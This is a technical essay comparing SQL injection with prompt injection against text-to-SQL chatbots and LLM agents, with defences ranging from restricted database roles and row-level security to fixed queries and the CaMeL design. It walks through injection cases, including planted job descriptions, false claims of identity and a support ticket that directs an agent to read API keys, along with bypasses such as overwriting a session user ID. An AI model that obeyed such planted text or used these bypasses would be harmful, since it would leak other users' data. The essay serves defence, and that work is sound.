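Getting past a read-only guard can require as much knowledge of SQL as ever, and sometimes more, because the attacker needs a command, or a way of writing one, that the guard's developer overlooked. The model may help by passing on the attacker's SQL, but it doesn't have to come up with the SQL itself.

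### Detection by signature

Signatures, the patterns from known attacks that a filter looks for, have never worked well against SQL injection either. Su and Wassermann point out that a filter that rejects quotation marks also rejects customers called O'Brian, yet misses an attack through a numeric value, which needs no quotation marks. They conclude that such filters can't guarantee anything about the structure of the finished query.

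SQL offers a better method of detection because it has a fixed grammar. A program can mark each input and parse the finished query to see where the input ended up. Ray and Ligatti show that a detector has to follow the input into the query while the application runs. Testing the application from outside or analysing its code in advance cannot detect these attacks precisely.

English has no grammar that separates a harmful instruction from a harmless sentence. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always rephrase the request. Tracing the input also helps little, because the model writes new text influenced by everything it has read rather than copying the attacker's words into identifiable places in the query.

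When a model accepts a user's false claim of identity, the query it writes may not look suspicious. Many classical SQL injection attacks leave an odd condition or a comment marker in the database's logs, but the model's query is an ordinary request for one user's email address. A monitor would have to compare the query with the login record to notice the problem.

David C suggests that logs can still help because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine the text. Failed tool calls may reveal the attacker before an attempt succeeds. Logs are more likely to help against someone typing into a chatbot than against someone who perfected a message elsewhere before planting it.

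### Proof that a repair works

Su and Wassermann turned their definition into a program called SQLCHECK and proved that it works. SQLCHECK surrounds each input with a random four-letter marker before the application builds its query. It then parses the query with a modified grammar, in which markers may surround only permitted kinds of node. If the parse fails, SQLCHECK blocks the query. Otherwise it removes the markers and passes the query on.

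The proof shows that SQLCHECK allows a query if and only if the query is grammatical and not an attack under the definition. In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests in each language. Each check took about three milliseconds.

The proof holds only if the developer marks every input and checks every query, and no attacker guesses the markers. The attacks in the test came from published exploits that were not written to defeat SQLCHECK. Most importantly, the theorem covers only attacks that fit its definition, so an injected function call can pass if the policy allows function calls.

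Ray and Ligatti also prove that, in a simplified version of SQL, any application that always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query is vulnerable to code injection. Parameterised queries avoid this because the input never becomes part of the query's text. This fix has lasted so long because the developer doesn't have to predict the attacker's input.

Pedro and colleagues knew of no comparable proof for a prompt. The detection rates for their second-model guard are useful evidence, but they don't cover all inputs as a proof would. Developers can prove things only about the parts outside the model, such as which tables a database role may read.

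### Whether SQL injection is now rare

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of data leaks then led to better defaults, and SQL injection is now rare on websites. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course, with a wave of breaches after developers put language models in most applications.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) seems at first to contradict the claim that SQL injection is rare. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, ranked SQL injection second, behind cross-site scripting and up from third the year before. The list was still MITRE's current edition in September 2026.

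MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of vulnerability records attributed to SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year. The whole dataset contained 39,080 records. GCVE listed 28,971 records for SQL injection in August 2026, but that total has accumulated over many years.

These figures count newly published flaws and don't measure how many websites have one. A flaw can have its own record whether the program is used by a dozen people or runs on a million sites. A company that finds SQL injection in its own website usually repairs it without publishing a record. MITRE attributes part of the recent rise in these figures to a larger total number of records and to changes in how organisations classify flaws. The share of records classified by the organisation that published them grew from 53% to 67%.

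More intensive searching also raises the counts. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new vulnerability records by mid-September 2026 and attributes the rise to AI-assisted research. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found the flaw in Supabase's dashboard.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) gives David C more support. It draws on tests of over 2.8 million applications and counts how many had at least one instance of each weakness, which is closer to a measure of prevalence. Injection as a whole fell from third place to fifth. OWASP describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact", unlike cross-site scripting, which is common but usually less harmful. But the injection category had more published vulnerabilities than any other.

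The two lists are compatible. A modern website is probably much less likely to contain SQL injection than one built in 2010, but the amount of software has grown, and researchers still find thousands of new instances. David C's remark is fair if it refers to the typical website, but wrong if it means that developers have stopped making the mistake.

Attackers also still exploit old kinds of flaws. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes a review by CISA, the United States' cybersecurity agency, which keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. About 41.5% of the catalogue's entries involve types of weakness that have appeared in MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA names injection among the recurring problems, and blames the culture of software companies more than technical difficulty.

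MITRE's latest list shows four exploited flaws for SQL injection and 20 for operating-system command injection, in which the input reaches the computer's command line instead of a database. The low count for SQL injection also fits its description as infrequent but serious.

Developers have to apply a known fix in each program, and they may not realise that they need it. MCP servers are a new kind of tool, but the ones for SQLite and Apache Doris contained classical SQL injection in the code around the model, decades after parameterised queries were introduced.

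Authorisation flaws, the nearest counterparts to the over-privileged chatbot and the claimed identity, have also moved up MITRE's list. Missing authorisation, where a program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, rose from ninth to fourth. A related weakness, in which a user changes an identifier to reach somebody else's data, rose from 30th to 24th. OWASP again put broken access control first. MITRE's change of method makes small movements hard to interpret, but the high positions show that these problems remain unsolved in conventional applications too.

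The public record for prompt injection is much thinner than for SQL injection. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, although few incidents involved it. The ranking was based 75% on practitioners' votes and 25% on data from 6,639 incidents. OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to block these attacks that few succeed.

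That explanation is possible, but low numbers could also mean that experts overestimated the risk or that detection and reporting are poor. Public vulnerability databases also mainly record faults in products. ServiceNow regarded its agents' behaviour as intended, so it had no fault to record after the ticket attack.

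## Defences that work against both

A database checks the rights of the connection's role on every statement, regardless of who or what wrote it. Restrictions inside the database therefore work against both SQL injection and a language model that an attacker has misled. Developers should start with these restrictions, then limit what the model can send to the database and what its text can influence.

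### A separate role for the chatbot

The job site's chatbot logged in as "postgres". Suppose that the developer gives it a role of its own instead:

```
CREATE ROLE job_chatbot LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON job_postings TO job_chatbot;
GRANT SELECT (user_id, name) ON users
  TO job_chatbot;
```

This role can read all the job postings and two columns of the users table. If a visitor asks the chatbot to delete that table or change a phone number, PostgreSQL returns an error. The planted job description that redirected a user's email address would fail too. An attacker exploiting a classical injection flaw in the chatbot's own code would face the same limits.

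A query for every column of the users table also fails. The PostgreSQL documentation gives the example of an accounts table in which ordinary users may read everything except the stored passwords. A user who queries the whole table gets an error instead of the permitted columns. A chatbot may respond to such an error by retrying with only the permitted columns, which does no harm.

The chatbot has to log in under the restricted role. If it logs in under a more powerful role and sends SET ROLE before each of the model's queries, PostgreSQL applies the restricted role's rights, but the model's SQL can switch back because the connection still uses the more powerful login. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10978* (2024), a notice about a bug in SET ROLE and a similar command, describes both commands as "not sandboxes for unvetted queries".

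A column grant applies equally to everyone who shares the role. The role above protects user 2's email address from user 1, but it also stops the chatbot from telling user 1 his own address.

### A policy that compares user IDs

Row-level security can make that distinction. The developer first grants the role the email column as well, then adds a policy:

```
ALTER TABLE users ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

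CREATE POLICY own_row ON users
FOR SELECT TO job_chatbot
USING (user_id =
  current_setting('app.user_id')::integer);
```

The last two lines compare the user_id in each row with a setting on the connection, named app.user_id. The application fills in this setting from its login record before it runs the model's query. When user 1 claims to be user 2, the database receives this:

```
BEGIN READ ONLY;
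SET LOCAL app.user_id = '1';
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2;
COMMIT;
```

The model wrote only the third line. PostgreSQL adds the policy's condition to it, so a row would have to belong to both user 1 and user 2, and the query returns nothing. LangShield's query rewriting had the same effect, but it depended on a separate parser finding every mention of the table. PostgreSQL applies the policy to the table itself, however complicated the query. If the application doesn't fill in the setting, the query fails with an error and returns no data.

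The setting is the weak point because the model's SQL can change it with set_config. If user 1 gets the model to change the ID to 2, the next query in the transaction returns user 2's email address. A single query may be enough if PostgreSQL runs set_config before it reads the table.

*Application users vs. Row Level Security* (2016), published by the PostgreSQL support company EnterpriseDB, warned years before text-to-SQL chatbots that this arrangement "collapses" once users can run arbitrary SQL. In a conventional application, that happens only if an attacker finds an injection flaw. In text-to-SQL, users influence the whole query, so it isn't safe to store their identity in a plain setting. The developer could forbid SET and withdraw the right to call set_config, but would then have to maintain another list of forbidden commands.

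### Identities that a query cannot change

The most direct solution is to give each user a database role and have the row-level security policy check the role's name. EnterpriseDB says PostgreSQL can handle large numbers of roles, though most web applications use a shared one. A newer alternative is to exchange the user's login token for one that the database accepts. Microsoft's *Implement row-level security with session context in Data API builder* describes a preview feature that does this for SQL Server, so that the database authenticates the individual user.

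An application that keeps one shared role can sign the ID. EnterpriseDB's version works like this:

1. Trusted code combines the username, the time and a secret, and calculates a signature from all three with a hash function.
2. It stores the username, time and signature together in the connection's setting.
3. The policy calls a function that reads the secret from a table closed to the shared role, recalculates the signature and returns the username only if the two signatures match.

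The model's SQL can still overwrite the setting, but it can't produce a valid signature for user 2 without the secret. However, it could reuse one of user 2's signed values if planted text had made the chatbot reveal it. The sample code records the time but never checks it, so signed values never expire. EnterpriseDB suggests adding an expiry check and tying each value to one database connection, and says the functions need more work before anyone relies on them.

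The same post describes a version without signatures. The application stores the username in a protected table under a long random number and puts only the number in the setting, so an attacker would have to guess another user's number. This version has to write to the database at each login, so it doesn't work on a read-only copy.

*The pg_session_jwt extension*, by the PostgreSQL hosting company Neon, describes an extension that bases the access check on the user's signed login token. If the developer has configured a key, the extension verifies the token inside the database. Without a key, it uses login details in PostgREST's format, so another program has to verify the token first.

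SQL Server has a simpler safeguard. The application can mark the ID as read-only when it sets it, and Microsoft says the value then can't change on that connection. MSSQLTips' *Beware of Side-Channel Attacks in Row-Level Security in SQL Server 2016* shows the database rejecting an attempt to replace customer 5 with customer 542. Values are changeable by default, so developers have to turn this protection on. Microsoft's own Data API builder, a program that gives applications controlled access to databases, leaves the login details it sends changeable. That is reasonable in a tool that never runs SQL written by users or models, but a developer who copied the call into a text-to-SQL application would recreate PostgreSQL's weakness.

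Even with a fixed ID, someone who can write queries may learn about hidden rows from errors. MSSQLTips gives the example of division by zero. An analyst could run a SQL Server query that divides by Eva's salary minus 60,000, and if it failed with that error, he would know she earns exactly 60,000 without ever seeing her row. PostgreSQL guards against this by checking the policy before the query's own conditions.

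### A view designed for generated SQL

Google has built a version of identity binding specifically for queries that nobody has checked. It calls the feature a parameterised secure view and offers it in AlloyDB, its database service compatible with PostgreSQL. For the job site, a view might look like this:

```
CREATE VIEW my_account
WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT name, email, phone FROM users
WHERE user_id = $@app_user_id;
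```

The last line has a placeholder for the user's ID. The security_barrier option prevents functions in a query from receiving a row's values before the view has filtered the rows. The chatbot's role can read the view but not the table behind it. To run a query, the application passes the model's SQL and the user's ID from the login to a function as separate arguments.

This function blocks workarounds that the plain setting allowed. According to Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views*, it rejects SET and any statement that writes data. It also prevents the model's SQL from calling the function again with a different ID, and blocks several extensions that open a new database session. By default, it also rejects requests for a query's execution plan, which could reveal information about hidden rows.

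The application must not concatenate the model's SQL into the function call, because a quotation mark in that SQL could end its argument early and the rest of the text would run outside the function's restrictions. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the model's entire query as a parameter.

Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* gives the example of an airline passenger who asks where his bag is. Even if the model writes a query for every bag, the database returns only his. The model can still misinterpret the question, but its query can't return rows he isn't allowed to see. Google offers a similar feature in Bigtable, a database for very large tables. Google Cloud's *Use parameterized views in agentic applications* explains that trusted code must supply the user's identity to Bigtable without exposing it to the model.

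### Who is exempt from row-level security

A policy gives no protection if the chatbot connects as a superuser or under a role with the BYPASSRLS attribute. The table's owner is normally exempt too, but the developer can change that:

```
ALTER TABLE users FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

In PostgreSQL, a table's owner bypasses row-level security by default. Many applications own their tables because they created them, so a chatbot that uses the application's role can read every row, even if the developer has written a correct policy and sees no error. FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY applies the policy to the owner, but the owner can still switch row-level security off. The chatbot should therefore have a role that owns no database objects.

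Views can also bypass a policy. They normally use their owner's rights, so a view that an administrator created can show rows that the policy hides. *Row security policies using session variable can be circumvented*, a report to PostgreSQL's bug list, describes this with a policy much like the one above. The role saw only the permitted rows when it queried the table, but saw every row through a view. Bytebase, which sells database management tools, recommends the security_invoker option, available since PostgreSQL 15, which makes the view use the rights of whoever queries it.

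PostgreSQL also ignores policies when it checks that a value is unique or that a reference points to an existing row. If the chatbot may add users and email addresses must be unique, an attacker can ask it to register somebody's address and learn from the error that the person already has an account. Giving the chatbot a read-only database role prevents this.

Developers can catch most of these mistakes by testing under the chatbot's real role, because an administrator's account can read every row whether or not the policy works.

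### Fixed queries with gaps for values

The closest equivalent of a parameterised query is a tool whose SQL the developer has written in advance. The model chooses the tool and fills in the values. For Alice's question about London, it might be:

```
SELECT title, salary, location
FROM job_postings
WHERE location = $1
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT $2
```

The model supplies "London" and 5, and the program sends them separately from the query. This tool can only list jobs by salary, whatever Alice writes or a job posting contains. If the model passes SQL as the location, the database searches for a place with that name.

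A second tool could return a user's contact details, with the ID taken from the login:

```
SELECT email, phone FROM users
WHERE user_id = $1
```

Here the model supplies no arguments to the tool. User 1 can still get the model to treat him as user 2, but the model cannot pass that identity to the tool.

Google's MCP Toolbox, an MCP server for databases, supports both kinds of value. Google's *AuthServices* describes "authenticated parameters", which the server fills with a field from the user's signed login token, replacing whatever the model supplied. The server can also refuse a call unless the user has logged in, but a tool that requires a login and still takes the user ID from the model would let any logged-in user ask for anyone's details.

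A developer who chooses this product also has to leave out a ready-made tool that Google advertises, because it executes any SQL.

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a design between fixed queries and free SQL. The server, part of Data API builder, has seven tools. One describes the available data, four create, read, update and delete records, one calculates totals and similar figures, and one runs stored procedures (routines the developer has saved in the database). The model picks a tool and supplies the arguments, and ordinary code builds the SQL. The developer configures which tables and columns each role may use.

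Microsoft left text-to-SQL out of the server mainly for reliability, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and makes subtle mistakes in complex queries. The design also keeps an attacker from adding a second statement or an unexpected function to the SQL.

An attacker can still misuse a permitted action. All seven tools are on by default, including the one that deletes records, and the announcement's sample configuration lets anonymous users perform every action on a table of customers. Someone who copied that sample into a public chatbot would let strangers delete customer records without writing any SQL. Microsoft lets developers switch off individual tools, exclude sensitive tables, or offer selected stored procedures as separate tools. The last option comes closest to a fixed query, but was still in preview according to the documentation.

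Fixed queries limit users to questions the developer foresaw. Alice could list jobs by salary, but couldn't ask which employers had raised their offers since March unless someone had written a query for it. Microsoft acknowledges that people often want a model for the same complex queries it gets wrong. For a customer-service chatbot, a few dozen fixed queries may cover most questions. An analyst exploring sales figures would lose most of the benefit of using a model, and is better served by generated SQL under a narrow role with secure views.

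Fixed queries also don't prevent all the effects of planted text. Text planted in a job description can still make the model tell Alice that there are no jobs, and a note in a customer's record can make the model pass the wrong number to a tool that changes orders.

### Rights that fall when the model reads a stranger's text

The support ticket was dangerous because the customer's words directed queries that ran with the service role's rights. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

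In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant would fetch the tickets with the developer's rights. As soon as it received the customer's message, the program around the assistant would switch the assistant to a connection with only the customer's rights. The message could still contain an instruction to read the table of API keys, but the database would reject the query. In the ServiceNow attack, the second agent would have had the rights of the ticket's author, who couldn't open the other ticket. The program would have to pass the restriction on with the request, because a second agent that started without it would undo the protection.

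The rule doesn't cover data that the model has already read. If the assistant had read the API keys earlier in the conversation, the customer could tell it in his message to post them in his ticket, which he is allowed to write in. A program that applies the rule should therefore also clear the earlier results or block writing.

The tickets in a list usually come from several people. To be safe, the assistant should keep only the rights that all of them share, which may be almost none. It could still summarise the tickets, since that needs no further queries, but it couldn't look up each customer's orders. For that, the developer would have to start a new conversation and type in the customer numbers. This is inconvenient, and it resembles the label creep that affected mandatory access control for agents.

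### Designs that keep data from choosing the next step

A system can also keep its rights and stop untrusted text from deciding how to use them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six designs that restrict what an agent can do:

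| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and doesn't see the results | Which fixed action runs, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | The values passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each record and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own record |
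| Dual model | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through placeholders; another, without tools, reads it | The contents behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any data arrives | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | The query, but not the wording of the answer |

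Map-reduce could protect the job site against the falsified answer, which LangShield guarded against only with a second model. Suppose Alice asks which jobs allow remote work. A separate model instance reads each description and returns yes or no, and ordinary code lists the jobs marked yes. An attacker who plants a description can get that job falsely listed as remote, but can't hide anyone else's vacancy.

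For an agent that answers questions from SQL databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that generated code, rather than a model, process the rows. The model writes the query and a program to analyse or chart the result before it sees any data, so instructions stored in the database never reach the model. But the agent can no longer tell from the rows that it queried the wrong table. A malicious user can still influence the program, so it should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox protects the machine, but the chart can still show data the user shouldn't see if the database role has permission to read it.

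CaMeL, the system that Ji and colleagues tricked into opening a front door, follows the "code, then execute" design. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it at Google and ETH Zurich. Suppose that a support manager asks an assistant to update customer 40's address from his latest ticket. A model that has seen only the manager's request writes a program along these lines:

```
ticket = latest_ticket(customer = 40)
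address = reader("Find the address", ticket)
update_address(customer = 40, address)
```

A separate piece of software then runs the program:

1. It fetches the ticket from the database. The model that wrote the program doesn't see the text.
2. It gives the ticket to the reader, a second model that has no tools and can only return an address.
3. It puts that address into the update, for the customer whom the manager named.

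If the ticket contains an instruction to copy the API keys, the model that reads it may try to follow it, but it has no tool for reading the keys and can't add a step to the program. The customer can still choose the address, which does no harm here because the address is his own.

The example would be much less safe if the program also took the customer number from the ticket, because the customer could then write someone else's number and change that person's address. The attacker at the front door made a similar swap when he replaced the guest's ID with his own. Identifiers that decide whose data changes should come from the login or the authorised user's request.

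CaMeL tracks how data flows through the program, so a system using it can also show the user which values came from an untrusted record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this could make human approval more efficient. No design of this kind can handle a request such as "do what the latest ticket asks", because the request leaves the choice of action to the ticket.

### Making the model harder to fool

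Developers train models to prioritise instructions over text in the data that only looks like an instruction. Models have become better at resisting such text since the job-site study, but the newer ones that Wang and colleagues tested still ran some planted SQL.

Applications can also mark untrusted text, as Supabase does with its random identifiers. David C reports that Microsoft found several ways of marking data that make injection harder, and that even enclosing outside content in XML tags can help.

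With a detector in place, an attacker has to deceive both the detector and the main model. Some detectors check only whether a request is on topic. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can put a genuine question and a forbidden one in the same message, and a detector that classifies the message as a whole may let both through. Attackers have defeated many published detectors by adapting their text to the particular detector.

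These measures are still worthwhile if something else limits the damage. Suppose that training and marking reduce the success rate of a planted text from one retrieval in ten to one in 500. The attack then needs an average of 500 retrievals instead of ten, which gives the site's staff much more time to find the text. The lower success rate does not justify giving the chatbot a more powerful role.

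### Approval and logs

Human approval works only when the person approving isn't the attacker. It can help a developer whose assistant has read a ticket containing malicious instructions. It wouldn't have helped on the job site, because the attacker was the one using the chatbot and would have approved deleting the users table.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it impractical for a person to confirm every query, because one question can lead to many queries. Approval is more realistic for a few serious actions, such as changing an email address or sending data outside the company. The approval request should state the effect plainly, for example by naming the account, the old address and the new one. Ordinary code should write this summary from the actual tool call, since a misled model could describe the call falsely.

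David C suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. A separate database role helps by distinguishing the chatbot's queries from the rest of the site's. But a monitor that looks only for errors will miss many attempts. Querying a forbidden column produces an error, while a row-level policy silently returns no rows, so user 1's repeated requests for user 2's email address look like searches with no results. The log should therefore include the logged-in user's ID and the number of rows returned. Because it will also contain private data, the chatbot's role shouldn't be able to read it.

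### The defences compared

The table below compares how well the defences work against classical SQL injection and the six patterns of privilege escalation. "Prevents" assumes a correct setup, in which the restricted role can't write or call functions that write for it, and a query can't change the ID that row-level security uses. None of the defences prevents inference, because an analyst can still combine permitted answers, as with the two averages that revealed Eva's salary.

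| Defence | SQL injection | Open request | Claimed identity | Stored text | Defeated read-only guard | Misjudged or inferable rule | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query alone | Prevents | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Does not help | Does not help |
| Restricted role and column grants | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
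| Row-level security with a protected ID | Limits | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Fixed queries with the ID from the login | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
| Rights lowered to those of a record's author | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Limits |
| Steps fixed before the model reads data | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Limits |
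| Trained resistance, marking and detectors | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Human approval | Does not help | Does not help | Does not help | Limits | Limits | Does not help | Limits |
| Logging | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
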